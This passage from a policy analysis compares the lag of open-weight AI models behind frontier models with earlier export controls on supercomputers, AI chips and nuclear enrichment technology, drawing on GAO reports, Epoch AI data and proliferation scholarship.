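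The objection to a fixed set is sound, but three eras provide only two halvings. Cloutier and colleagues also chose the models, and chose the benchmarks partly by taste. Matching the model that opened an era is easier than matching the current leader, which has had months to improve.

Other evidence on the trend conflicts. AISI found that the lag on cyber tasks fell from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, using external data, also described the gap narrowing over two years, to between four and eight months. The WeirdML team found that the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model, and has grown since. If the gap does move in cycles, the trend depends on the starting date. January 2025 was the end of a catch-up, so open-weight models appear to fall behind in almost any comparison that starts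 there.

### Errors in both directions

The difference between results on public and private benchmarks suggests that open-model developers tune their models to well-known tests more than closed developers do, or filter test questions out of their training data less carefully. Epoch AI cites this as one reason its own estimate of the lag may be too short. The WeirdML team suspects that private tests also understate the lag, because developers train on the kinds of tasks that are easy to turn into benchmarks. Closed developers have more business customers and learn more from real work.

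These estimates also leave out unreleased closed models. Epoch can only score models with enough public results, and Raschka counts only models on public sale. If a laboratory had its model for two months before releasing it, Kimi K3's lag would grow from 95 days to more than five months.

Other errors make open models look worse than they are. Several evaluators run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their test questions private, and these companies sometimes run the models slightly wrong. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and reproduced two of Z.ai's published results, so bad hosting is unlikely to explain the model's low PortBench score. Developers of closed models may also have an advantage on supposedly private tests. For example, OpenAI has access to most problems in one of the mathematics benchmarks that the WeirdML team used. Evaluators also usually test more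 closed models than open ones, which makes it more likely that a closed model will pass a given score by luck.

AISI thinks its setup slightly underestimated open models because it did no special tuning to improve their performance. It also gave every model the same number of tokens rather than the same budget. A full attempt at one of its simulated attacks cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus, although the extra attempts wouldn't help much if DeepSeek got stuck at the same step every time.

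Given these errors, a reasonable estimate is that open-weight models in 2026 trail the frontier by three to six months on familiar kinds of test. The lag is more likely six to ten months on long or unfamiliar tasks, though the upper end of that range depends on private benchmarks, which have their own problems.

### A faster frontier with a lag of months

According to Epoch AI, open models took about 14 months to match GPT-4's capabilities, and DeepSeek-V2 was the first to do so. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which uses only the WeirdML test, also finds that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4. On Raschka's index, OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, stayed ahead of open models for 130 days, and Fable 5.1 did so for 64 days. The scales differ, so these numbers do not form a single trend, but open models took not much more than a year to reach each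 level they have matched so far.

The frontier moved faster over the same period. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, the leading score on Epoch's index rose from 126 to 130, about 3 points a year. Since September 2024 it has risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. A steady four-month lag therefore means a gap of nearly five points at the new rate, up from one at the old rate.

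Epoch's measurements do not show whether the leaders' advantage has grown in this way. The average gap went from 7 points to 8, but the interval around the earlier figure ran from 0 to 14. The change is unclear partly because GPT-4 was a large jump, which left open models far behind in 2023 even though the frontier was moving slowly.

Task length shows the effect more clearly. At Mozilla's ratio of 1.74, a closed model that can handle 12-hour tasks is about five hours ahead of its open rival. After both task lengths double, the closed model can handle 24-hour tasks and is about ten hours ahead, although the lag is still 4.4 months. The open model could then do a 12-hour job, but a 20-hour job would require the closed one.

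All these lags were measured on gaps that have already closed. When Raschka wrote, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 337, so nobody could yet measure how long open-weight models would take to reach Fable 5.2's level. AISI gave the same caveat in July about the large jumps in hacking ability that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Past lags give reason to expect open-weight models to catch up within months, but that pattern could break if a leading developer finds something unusually hard to copy.

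### What the lag would have been without controls

American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China began before Epoch's series starts in January 2023, so the series contains no period without them. The restrictions may have both lengthened and shortened the lag. A shortage of chips makes training harder, but Hindustan Times reports that it was also part of the reason Chinese laboratories concentrated on models that run efficiently. A four-month lag could mean that the restrictions added two months, or that they shortened the lag overall because the push for efficiency outweighed the shortage.

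American open models make a poor comparison group. Amazon can buy chips that Moonshot cannot, yet Amazon's Ergo was further behind the frontier than Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which scores 140.8 on Epoch's index. Two days later it released GPT-5, which scores 150, so it could clearly have published the weights of a better model. The open-weight lag therefore depends on which weights companies choose to publish as well as on what they can build.

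Comparing countries partly avoids this problem, because it includes models that Chinese companies sell but do not publish. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with lags ranging from four to 14 months. This is longer than the open-weight lag partly because Meta, an American company, published some of the best open models in the early years. The WeirdML team likewise found a notably larger gap for Chinese open models than for open models overall before July 2024, and almost the same gap afterwards. But the comparison between countries also starts in 2023, and we can't observe how far Chinese models would have trailed if China could have bought whatever chips it wanted.

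The effect of even a clear change in policy would be hard to detect in these figures. Epoch's interval for 2023 to 2025 was about four months wide, and a different definition of catching up moved its 2026 estimate by two months, so a one-month delay caused by a control would be hard to see. To find the control's effect, researchers would need to know what chips the followers had, what they had planned to train, and what they trained instead.

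## Export controls on computers, from the Cold War to AI chips

The United States restricted exports of powerful computers for decades before it restricted AI chips. Computers improved so quickly in that time that ordinary desktop machines matched the best machines of the previous decade. These controls are the closest earlier case of an attempt to slow diffusion while the frontier advances.

In 1949 Western governments set up CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet Union and its satellites. Any member could block another member's export. Supercomputers became a concern in the mid-1970s, when the American company Cray Research began selling them. Japan learned to build them in the early 1980s, and in 1984 the American and Japanese governments agreed to coordinate their sales to other countries. *U.S. Export Control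 Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (Johnston 1998) reports that this worked until the mid to late 1980s. The machines were large, manufacturers built only a few, and buyers needed long-term support from the manufacturer, so it was hard to get one secretly and keep it running.

It is less clear how far the controls held back Soviet computing. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006), treats the "woeful state" of Soviet-bloc technology at the end of the Cold War as a sign of CoCom's effect. *High-Performance Computing*, by American and Russian computer scientists (Goodman, Levin and colleagues 1994), instead blames a cumbersome political and economic system and a weak industrial base. Soviet factories could not reliably mass-produce chips with more than about 30,000 transistors, while Western factories put over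 a million on a chip. Soviet policy also forbade designers to use Western parts. The designers made up for slow chips by running many in parallel and writing better algorithms, which the Russian contributors thought had worked very well for the most important uses. The Soviet Union would therefore have trailed without an embargo, though perhaps by less.

### A limit that kept moving

Regulators chose to separate supercomputers from ordinary computers by their MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. They calculated this number from a machine's design, so it measured raw speed but not how well the machine did any particular job.

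In 1992 the Commerce Department required a licence for computers above 195 MTOPS, and in 1994 it raised the threshold to 1,500. By 1998 the average desktop computer was faster than a supercomputer as defined in 1992.

In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers for computer exports. Buyers in Western Europe, Japan and a few other places could buy any computer without a licence, while those in countries such as Iran and North Korea could buy almost none. Russia, China, India and Pakistan were in the third tier, where civilian buyers needed a licence only for computers above 7,000 MTOPS, and military buyers for those above 2,000. The civilian limit then rose, as McLoughlin and Fergusson record.

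| Announced | Limit for civilian buyers in Russia and China (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose 27-fold in a little over six years, doubling about every 16 months. The usual version of Moore's law, with chip performance doubling every 18 months, would have given an 18-fold rise. The last of these limits matched the performance of a popular server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors. The separate limit for military buyers disappeared in 2000. By 2004 most new desktop computers reached between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, so an ordinary office machine could exceed the level at which a Russian university had needed a licence eight years earlier.

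### When a limit can work

The Commerce and Defense departments had paid for the study behind the 1996 rules, *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995). According to the study, a limit on computer exports can achieve something only if three conditions hold: some important military task needs a high-performance computer, some country of concern could carry out that task if it got one, and the machines have features that let a government control them. Goodman and Wolcott restated these conditions with Patrick Homer in a 1998 sequel, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*.

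How hard a computer is to control depends on its power, its size, how easily the owner can upgrade it, how many have been sold, whether the makers sell directly or through resellers, and the price of the cheapest version. Together these features determine a lower bound, the performance that a determined buyer can get despite the rules. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart assumed that a model came within such a buyer's reach after about two years on open sale. By then the first owners were replacing their machines and the maker no longer knew where the old ones went.

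A limit makes sense only if it falls between the lower bound and the performance that the military task needs. Suppose anyone can get 5,000 MTOPS and the task needs 10,000. A limit of 6,000 would keep the task out of reach. A limit of 2,000 would be no more effective and would burden thousands of harmless buyers, while a limit of 12,000 would allow exports of computers that can perform the task. If the task needs only 1,000 MTOPS, no limit can keep it out of reach.

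Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in 1995 and expected it to reach 7,000 by 1997. Many of the American military's own applications clustered at about 7,000, and others at 10,000 or more. A limit could therefore protect the first group for only about two years. For the second, call the task's requirement U, the lower bound B and the bound's yearly growth factor g. The time left is

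t = ln(U / B) / ln(g)

Growth from 4,500 to 7,000 MTOPS in two years makes g about 1.25, so in 1997 a task that needed 10,000 MTOPS had about 1.6 years left. Officials came to roughly the same view. William Reinsch, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, testified in September 1998 that the government could not realistically keep machines much below 10,000 MTOPS from weapons organisations (U.S. Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, *GAO Report on High Performance Computers*, 1999). But he was defending a policy he had helped make, and he had not measured the bound.

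Reinsch also argued that the government could still control the top of the range, which had risen from hundreds of MTOPS to tens of thousands. Such controls can preserve a capability gap, but they cannot keep a fixed task out of reach for long.

Computers below the lower bound could already do many of the tasks that worried people. Engineers designed the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter aircraft, on a Cray rated at 958 MTOPS, and Reinsch said that every bomb in the American nuclear arsenal had taken less computing power to design than many workstations then offered. But the performance a country needs also depends on what else it has. The Department of Energy concluded in June 1998 that faster computers would help China's nuclear programme most, especially under a ban on test explosions, because China had data from earlier tests to use in simulations. A country building its first,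 simple bomb could manage with personal computers. India and Pakistan had just tested weapons, so they could then make better use of computers rated between 1,000 and 4,000 MTOPS than they could before the tests.

### Many small machines in place of one large one

The 1996 limits applied to each machine separately. A weapons laboratory in a third-tier country could not buy a 7,000 MTOPS computer without a licence, but it could buy four 1,900 MTOPS computers from a seller who did not ask what they were for, then connect them. Their theoretical total was 7,600 MTOPS. Some models also had empty slots for more processors, so the owner could upgrade them without the maker's help or knowledge.

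A cluster seldom performs as well as its total suggests. Some steps in a calculation have to wait for earlier ones, and the machines lose time exchanging data. If a share s of the work cannot be divided, N machines speed up the whole job by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s) / N)

If 5 per cent of the work cannot be divided, 100 machines run about 17 times as fast as one. Software is another obstacle. Goodman, Levin and colleagues report that Intel spent hundreds of person-years on the programs that managed its parallel computers, and they considered the hardware nearly useless without them. Clustering therefore weakened the limit most for buyers with good programmers and problems that divide easily.

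There is some evidence that buyers did this. A House committee chaired by Christopher Cox reported in 1999 that Chinese users were linking less powerful American machines to get more speed. In 1998, US agencies had told the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, that they had no evidence of anyone illegally upgrading an exported machine. Both may be right, because linking legally bought computers did not necessarily break any rule.

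Officials and advisers looked for a better measure. GAO suggested judging each computer by the highest speed it could reach after upgrades, or requiring makers to alter machines to prevent upgrades. Others proposed controlling the switches and cables that join computers, but foreign suppliers sold these cheaply. A study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, concluded in 2001 that no single number could describe a system's performance and that the government should drop the controls. In 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, the looser group that had replaced CoCom, agreed on a new measure of speed that counted a different kind of operation but left most of these problems unaddressed.

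### The Russian weapons laboratories

In 1996 Hewlett-Packard and IBM asked for permission to sell supercomputers to Russia's Ministry of Atomic Energy, and the American government refused. In February 1997 the minister, Viktor Mikhailov, announced that he had American supercomputers anyway. Silicon Graphics, which had recently bought Cray, had sold machines of about 4,500 MTOPS to the Chelyabinsk-70 nuclear weapons laboratory without a licence. According to Johnston, linking them could have given the laboratory 9,000 or even 14,000 MTOPS. Another weapons laboratory, Arzamas-16, got 16 or 17 IBM computers, depending on the account. An IBM subsidiary later pleaded guilty to 17 counts and paid $8.5 million, the maximum fine.

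Under the 1996 rules, the exporter decided whether a buyer was civilian or military. The Russians had told Silicon Graphics that the computers were for environmental science, and its chief executive said the company had been naive. But a 1995 Commerce Department handbook and the buyer's own website both identified the buyer as a nuclear weapons site. Gary Milhollin, who campaigned against the spread of nuclear weapons, told Congress that the government would probably never have known about the sale if Mikhailov had not boasted about it.

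The licence requirement had stopped the first two sales to the laboratories. The later ones went through because the new rules left the check to a company with a reason not to look closely, not because the laboratories could find the machines on a second-hand market. The sales therefore do not prove that Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart were right to call machines in this range, which included those of 4,500 MTOPS, uncontrollable. Even after the sales, the government had some power over where the machines went. After two years of talks, Russia moved the IBM computers from Arzamas-16 to a commercial computing centre, and in 1997 China sent back a Sun Microsystems computer that had reached a military institute through a Hong Kong dealer.

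### The dispute over the evidence

After these sales, a Senate subcommittee asked GAO to examine the reasoning behind the 1996 rules. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) makes two main criticisms of the Stanford study. The first is that Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart gave no evidence for their claim that machines below 7,000 MTOPS were uncontrollable. They gave a wide range, from 200 units to several thousand, for the point at which tracking became hard, and they called the cost of stopping leaks intolerable without estimating it. The second is that they described only American military uses of such computers, although they had been asked to assess how countries of concern could use them for military purposes.

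GAO did its own survey of suppliers and found that American companies dominated sales abroad, and that their few serious competitors were in Japan and Germany, which had similar controls. Russia had apparently never built a computer faster than 2,000 MTOPS, and the fastest confirmed Chinese machines reached about 2,500. GAO concluded that countries in the third tier could not readily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from suppliers not bound by such controls.

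In response to the second criticism, Goodman said that the government did not collect the data needed for such an assessment, and that his team had recommended it start. This is a fair defence of the study, but it doesn't explain why the administration went ahead without the assessment. On the first criticism, Reinsch told the U.S. Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs that Goodman's team had confidential data from computer companies that it could not publish. He also said GAO had given the right answer to the wrong question. He thought it did not matter whether foreign companies made equally good computers, because thousands of American ones were already in Europe and Asia, where a buyer could order a used one over the internet. An official of a close European ally had told a newspaper that his government advised exporters to ignore American rules on resale.

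The two sides were considering different ways of getting a computer. GAO had good evidence that a few countries controlled the supply of new computers. Reinsch plausibly described how machines leaked but had no figure for how many had. His sales figures suggest where tracking would become difficult. Thousands of machines were sold between 1,000 and 5,000 MTOPS, a few thousand between 5,000 and 10,000, and some hundreds above that. If it took several thousand sales to make a class of machine untraceable, the lower bound was somewhere near 10,000 MTOPS, but if 200 were enough, the government had little left to control.

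Tracking also cost less than "intolerable" suggests, at least for direct sales. American companies exported 220 machines above 2,000 MTOPS to the third tier between January 1996 and September 1997. Reinsch complained that a six-week trip to inspect 20 computers cost $30,000 to $40,000, or at most $2,000 each. At that rate, travel to inspect all 220 would have cost less than half a million dollars. However, an inspection showed only that the computer was still there, not what its owner did with it, and China did not agree to inspections until 1998. By January 2002, the backlog had reached about 700 inspections, some for computers no longer under export controls.

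The administration did not follow the Stanford framework either. If nobody could control machines below 4,000 MTOPS, the 2,000 MTOPS limit for military buyers could not keep those machines from a determined laboratory. Officials could not tell GAO how they had chosen the lower limit. As late as 2000, a second GAO report, *Export Controls*, criticized the government for repeatedly raising the limits on the grounds that computers were "widely available" and "uncontrollable" without clearly defining either term.

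### Lost sales and a substitute from India

Computer companies argued throughout that the controls cost them sales without denying anyone a computer. *Export Controls Industrial Policy in Reverse* cites a 1987 National Academy of Sciences estimate that put losses from the whole American control system at $9.3 billion a year. An industry-friendly council later claimed losses of $640 million and about 12,000 jobs from the controls on high-performance computers alone. In 2004, China still bought only 3 per cent of American exports of computers and components.

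India was the companies' favourite example. In 1990 Cray applied for a licence to sell it a supercomputer. The review took so long that the deal collapsed in 1993. By then India had built its own supercomputer and was offering it for sale in competition with Cray. Supporters answered that the controls had delayed India's nuclear work by several years and that Cray had lost nothing to a foreign rival, since India had to build the machine itself.

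On the evidence, the supporters had the stronger case in this argument. India's Param computers ran first on British processors and later on American ones, and American officials believed they reached only about 2,000 MTOPS in 1998. India built the computers itself but still used foreign chips, and the United States had largely stopped controlling those chips in 1989.

### The AI chip controls

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began restricting China's access to advanced computing chips, computers that contain them, and equipment for making advanced chips. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, the October 2023 revision, says the purpose is to limit weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance, and the AI models that could help with them.

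The 2022 rule covered chips that met two thresholds. The first was a score of at least 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it worked on. Nvidia's A100 scored 4,992 because it performed 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. The second was a data exchange rate with other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. This addressed the old problem of clustering, since a chip with slow connections is less useful in a large group. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which computed as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. It later made a similar version of the H100, the H800.

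In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test, so speed alone could bring a chip under the rule, and added a test of performance relative to chip size to catch smaller chips. It also extended the licence requirement to many more countries, through which chips might reach China, and to companies anywhere whose parent was based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. By default, BIS would refuse licences for sales to those companies and grant them for sales to most other buyers.

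Exporters complained that the 2022 rule had arrived without warning and was too complicated for most companies to follow. BIS replied that six months' notice would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and parts. Stockpiling is a problem for any control on durable goods, because a chip bought the day before a rule takes effect can train models for years.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a much broader rule, known as the AI diffusion rule. It sorted the world into three groups, much as the 1996 rules had sorted it into four. Close allies could buy chips freely, most other countries faced caps on how many they could buy, and China and other embargoed countries remained shut out. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, so nobody knows whether worldwide caps would have reduced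 smuggling.

The government tightened and then loosened its limits on direct sales to China. After the 2023 revision Nvidia made another chip for the Chinese market, the H20, which was slow enough to be legal. The government stopped those sales in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, which computes six to seven times as fast as the H20, to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 per cent of the revenue. The licence requirement started at a score of 4,800. In January 2026 BIS issued a rule that it would consider licences case by case for chips scoring below 21,000, such as the H200, which scores about 15,800.

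The ceiling for chips that China might be allowed to buy had thus risen more than fourfold in 27 months, faster than the MTOPS limit rose in the 1990s. The comparison is imperfect, because exporters still needed a licence for every H200 and BIS could refuse it. Officials in the 1990s also raised the limit for a different reason, arguing that they could no longer control the machines. Nobody claimed that Chinese companies could already get as many H200s as they wanted, and the administration argued mainly for keeping American companies in the market.

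### Smuggling and Chinese training runs

Smugglers have taken a substantial number of chips to China, though nobody knows how many. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled in during 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. Prosecutions provide firmer but much smaller numbers. In December 2025 the Justice Department described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips in about seven months.

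At an assumed price of $30,000 each, $160 million buys about 5,300 chips. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, and its figures imply that this took 57 days. One smuggling network of this size could therefore supply enough chips for more than two such runs at once. A developer that wanted a cluster of 100,000 chips would need all the chips from about 19 such networks. Smuggling can therefore support a capable follower much more easily than it can support a developer trying to match the largest American clusters.

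DeepSeek-V3, often cited as proof that the controls failed, was trained on H800s, which were legal to sell to China until October 2023. The run therefore mainly shows what the gap in the 2022 rule allowed. It also shows how much good engineers can do with slower connections, as Soviet designers had done with slower chips. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, run into persistent technical problems, and gone back to Nvidia's for training. These accounts suggest that the controls have made training harder, but they don't show how many months of delay resulted.

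Chinese developers can also legally rent computing power in another country, an option Russian laboratories lacked. The 2022 and 2023 rules governed chip exports and generally did not prevent such rentals. A government that chose to control rentals would find it easier than controlling chips already in China, because the data centre's owner can see who the customer is and cut off the service.

### Applying the old framework to AI chips

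The features that Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart used to judge computers give mixed results for AI chips.

| | Supercomputer, mid-1980s | Server, late 1990s | AI chip, 2020s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Large | Small and easy to move | Fits in a hand |
| Number sold | Few | Thousands | Millions |
| Seller | The maker | Makers and resellers | Makers, server builders and resellers |
| Number needed for the controlled use | One | One, or a few linked together | Thousands, linked together |

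A single AI chip would have failed every test of controllability in 1995. Goodman, Levin and colleagues had already pointed out in 1994 that tens or hundreds of ordinary microprocessors fitted in a suitcase. The current controls are more workable than this suggests because frontier developers need so many chips. A handful of computers helped a Russian laboratory a great deal, but a handful of smuggled AI chips does little for a developer that needs thousands. Those thousands also need a large building, a great deal of electricity and engineers to keep them running, so controlling a frontier cluster is more like controlling a 1980s supercomputer than controlling individual chips. The controls do much less against a buyer who only wants to run a downloaded model, which may take just eight chips.

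American companies and a few competitors in allied countries already dominated the computer market in the 1990s, so the small number of suppliers is not entirely new. The larger change is that the controls now reach the factories that make the chips. In the 1990s many countries could make a decent microprocessor, so a buyer who could not get the finished computer could buy the parts. Today TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns. The Netherlands has not allowed ASML to sell those machines to China.

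China has also sought substitutes, and they too have depended on foreign parts. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights found silicon made by TSMC inside one of Huawei's AI processors, much as India's supercomputers had contained American processors. Chinese chipmakers have more money, engineers and customers than India's computer builders had, and in 2025 the Chinese authorities discouraged those customers from buying Nvidia's H20 so that they would buy Chinese chips instead. A control that keeps Nvidia out gives Huawei buyers it might not otherwise have won. Reinsch had warned that controls would help Korean, Taiwanese and European computer makers in the same way, but his prediction was never tested because the United States kept relaxing its limits on computer exports.

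Exporters now lose much more from controls than before. When the government stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion in a quarter with revenue of $44 billion. A company that can lose this much has good reason to design chips just below any limit, as Nvidia did with the A800 and the H20. Regulators then have to decide whether to lower the limit again.

The framework also needs a correction for AI. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart treated the computing power that a military task needs as roughly fixed, while the power that anyone could get kept rising. With AI the requirement falls too, as algorithms improve. If it falls by a factor of r each year, the time before a fixed capability comes within reach is

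t = ln(U / B) / ln(g × r)

Suppose a capability needs 100 times the compute that a restricted developer can get, and smuggling, renting and domestic production increase that supply by half each year. If the requirement stayed fixed, the control would hold for 11 years. If the requirement fell by a factor of 3 a year, the slowest of the published estimates for language models, the control would hold for about three years. At a factor of 16, it would hold for about 17 months, and even enforcement that stopped the developer's supply from growing at all would extend that only to 20 months.

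## When restriction held and when it failed: nuclear weapons, satellite navigation and encryption

Computers became so fast and cheap that limits on exporting them no longer protected much. By contrast, although the leading countries' nuclear bombs became thousands of times more powerful in 16 years, only nine states have nuclear weapons today, as Brewer, Goldenberg and colleagues (2020) note in *Toward a More Proliferated World?*. The United States tried to give civilians a weaker version of satellite navigation and foreigners a weaker version of encryption, but largely gave up both attempts in 2000.

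### Nuclear weapons and the forecasts of the 1960s

The Hiroshima bomb of 1945 exploded with the force of about 15,000 tons of TNT. In 1952 the United States tested a thermonuclear device, in which a fission explosion sets off fusion, with a force of about 10 million tons. In 1961 the Soviet Union tested one of about 50 million tons. Governments funded these weapons through taxes rather than sales, so the leading programmes lost no revenue by keeping them from other countries.

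Other countries soon followed the United States in building nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after the United States. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009), a history of nuclear forecasts, reports that only five days earlier, American intelligence had still given mid-1953 as the most likely date. Britain followed in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. China took only 32 months to get from its first fission bomb to a thermonuclear one.

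American officials expected many more countries to follow. In February 1963 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, told President Kennedy that at least eight new nuclear powers might emerge within ten years, and perhaps many more after that as production costs fell by a factor of 2 to 5. A month later, in *The President's News Conference*, Kennedy (1963) said he feared there would be 10 nuclear powers instead of 4 by 1970, and 15 or 20 by 1975. By 1975 there were at most seven, counting Israel, which has never admitted having the bomb, and India, which had tested a device but built no arsenal.

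Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, and his forecast described what might happen without one. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a partial ban that August, so the forecast was not simply wrong. But the ban allowed underground tests, and a country can build a crude uranium bomb without testing it, as the United States did with the bomb it dropped on Hiroshima. The treaty therefore explains only a small part of the difference between the forecast and what happened.

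Of McNamara's eight countries, China, Israel, India and South Africa eventually built nuclear weapons, and South Africa later dismantled its own. Sweden, Australia, Japan and West Germany never built any. In 1962 the British writers Leonard Beaton and John Maddox listed ten countries and the date by which each could have a bomb, from Canada in 1957 to Australia in 1971. They did no better than McNamara, as only three of the ten ever built one. But they also recorded what each country wanted, and marked most of them as non-nuclear in mood.

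### Scarce uranium or too little motive?

One explanation for the small number of nuclear states is that the material is hard to make. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and a bomb typically uses uranium enriched to about 90 per cent. An enrichment plant gets there in stages. Each stage splits the uranium into a slightly richer stream and a slightly poorer one, and the separation factor α measures how far apart they are. In an ideal plant the number of stages is

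n = 2 ln(R₂ / R₁) / ln α

where R is the ratio of uranium-235 to the other uranium, before (R₁) and after (R₂) enrichment. Going from 0.7 to 90 per cent raises this ratio about 1,260 times.

The wartime plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, used gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through porous barriers. The separation factor (α) for this process is at most 1.004, which implies about 3,600 stages. A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier isotope collects at the wall. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (Physics Today, 2008) give the centrifuge an α of 1.2 to 1.5 and say that even an early design needs only 30 to 40 stages.

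R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT who once advised the State Department, argued in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that nearly any state could build basic centrifuges without foreign help or controlled parts. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) gives his comparison between Oak Ridge and a small centrifuge plant. Oak Ridge employed 12,000 people at its peak, covered 44 acres and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. A few engineers and a few dozen technicians could build the centrifuge plant, which would make enough uranium for one bomb a year, fit in a school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator. In 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million.

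A centrifuge plant is also hard to find. According to Physics Today, it uses about 160 watts per square metre, roughly as much as a restaurant, while a diffusion plant uses 10,000. A centrifuge plant also leaks so little gas that detectors more than a few kilometres away would miss it. This is a serious problem for international inspectors, who can't physically stop cheating and have to discover it early enough for other governments to act. A civil plant that makes fuel for one commercial reactor could make enough uranium for dozens of bombs a year, and its owner could start the conversion within days.

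Kemp's evidence comes from the history of centrifuge programmes in about twenty countries. In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency, writes that thirteen built enrichment facilities without outside help. Jenkins stresses that Kemp doesn't want to abolish technology controls. The controls force a country to develop its own machines, spend time fixing them and settle for worse ones. But in an interview for MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp said that the technical barrier had disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s, and that most countries with the necessary technology, including Italy and Sweden, had chosen to stop before building a bomb. He wants governments to pay more attention to why states want nuclear weapons.

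Technology does not seem to have been the main obstacle for countries that tried to build nuclear weapons. Hymans (2013), in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, counted 17 projects with a clear government commitment to building a bomb. All seven that started before 1970 succeeded, after about seven years on average. Of the ten that started later, only three had succeeded by 2013, and those took about 17 years. If technology were the main obstacle, the later projects should have been quicker and failed less often.

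Hymans attributes the slowdown mostly to bad management. The early projects gave scientists considerable independence, even in the Soviet Union, while many later leaders interfered in technical decisions and preferred loyal staff to competent ones. Iraq spent about a billion dollars over nearly a decade and produced no highly enriched uranium. That is 50 times Kemp's price for a small plant, so his figure is a better guide to what a competent team would spend than to what a typical government would.

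However, the failure rate doesn't show that the technology stayed difficult. Failures become more common even as the task gets easier if well-run countries lose interest and badly run ones keep trying. Hymans himself notes that projects shifted from mostly developed countries to mostly developing ones. Kemp accepts that Libya, and possibly Iraq, lacked the institutions to run a research programme. The two accounts largely fit together, since many states that could have built a bomb didn't want one and several of those that did couldn't manage the work.

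Security guarantees, treaties and the threat of sanctions all discourage states from seeking nuclear weapons. Brewer and colleagues treat these as the main barriers and worry that America's allies are losing confidence in its protection. Hymans argues more simply that states abstain because the bomb is useless for almost all military purposes. Inspection seems to have mattered less than its supporters suggest, at least early on. Hymans notes that inspections were feeble until the early 1990s, when the slowdown in proliferation was already two decades old. Inspectors missed Iraq's programme altogether until the Gulf War ended in 1991.

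Lack of motive is therefore probably the main reason most countries on the forecasters' lists have no bomb. Scarce material and controls on technology matter mainly for the few that wanted one. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country with the physical ability to build atomic weapons had resisted the temptation to do so. If Beaton and Maddox were right about Canada, it was already a counterexample.

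### The Khan network

The best-known leak of centrifuge technology began inside a civilian company. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands for Urenco, a British, German and Dutch enrichment consortium. After India's nuclear test in 1974, he copied centrifuge designs and took them home, where he used them and his European contacts to build the plant that fuelled Pakistan's first bomb. He then sold old parts and blueprints to Iran and Libya, according to Physics Today. Iraq turned down his offer because it feared a trap, and got help from disaffected German engineers instead.

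Khan's customers got much less from this than he had. Iran received its first blueprints and components in 1987 and began testing a complete group of 164 linked centrifuges in April 2006, 19 years later. Some of that delay was voluntary, because Iran suspended enrichment during negotiations. Libya gave up its programme under British and American pressure without producing a weapon. The customers had escaped the export controls, but they still had to make thousands of delicate machines work together. Someone who copies an AI model can use it without comparable work.

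Nuclear restriction also never stopped a country's first, simple bombs from being dangerous. Kennedy observed that a new nuclear power might test 10 or 15 times and still have nothing like the superpowers' megaton weapons, but its bomb could be two or three times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. American forecasters were right that no other country would match the superpowers' arsenals during the Cold War, but that gap gave little protection to a new nuclear state's neighbours.

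### Satellite navigation: a deliberate error of 100 metres

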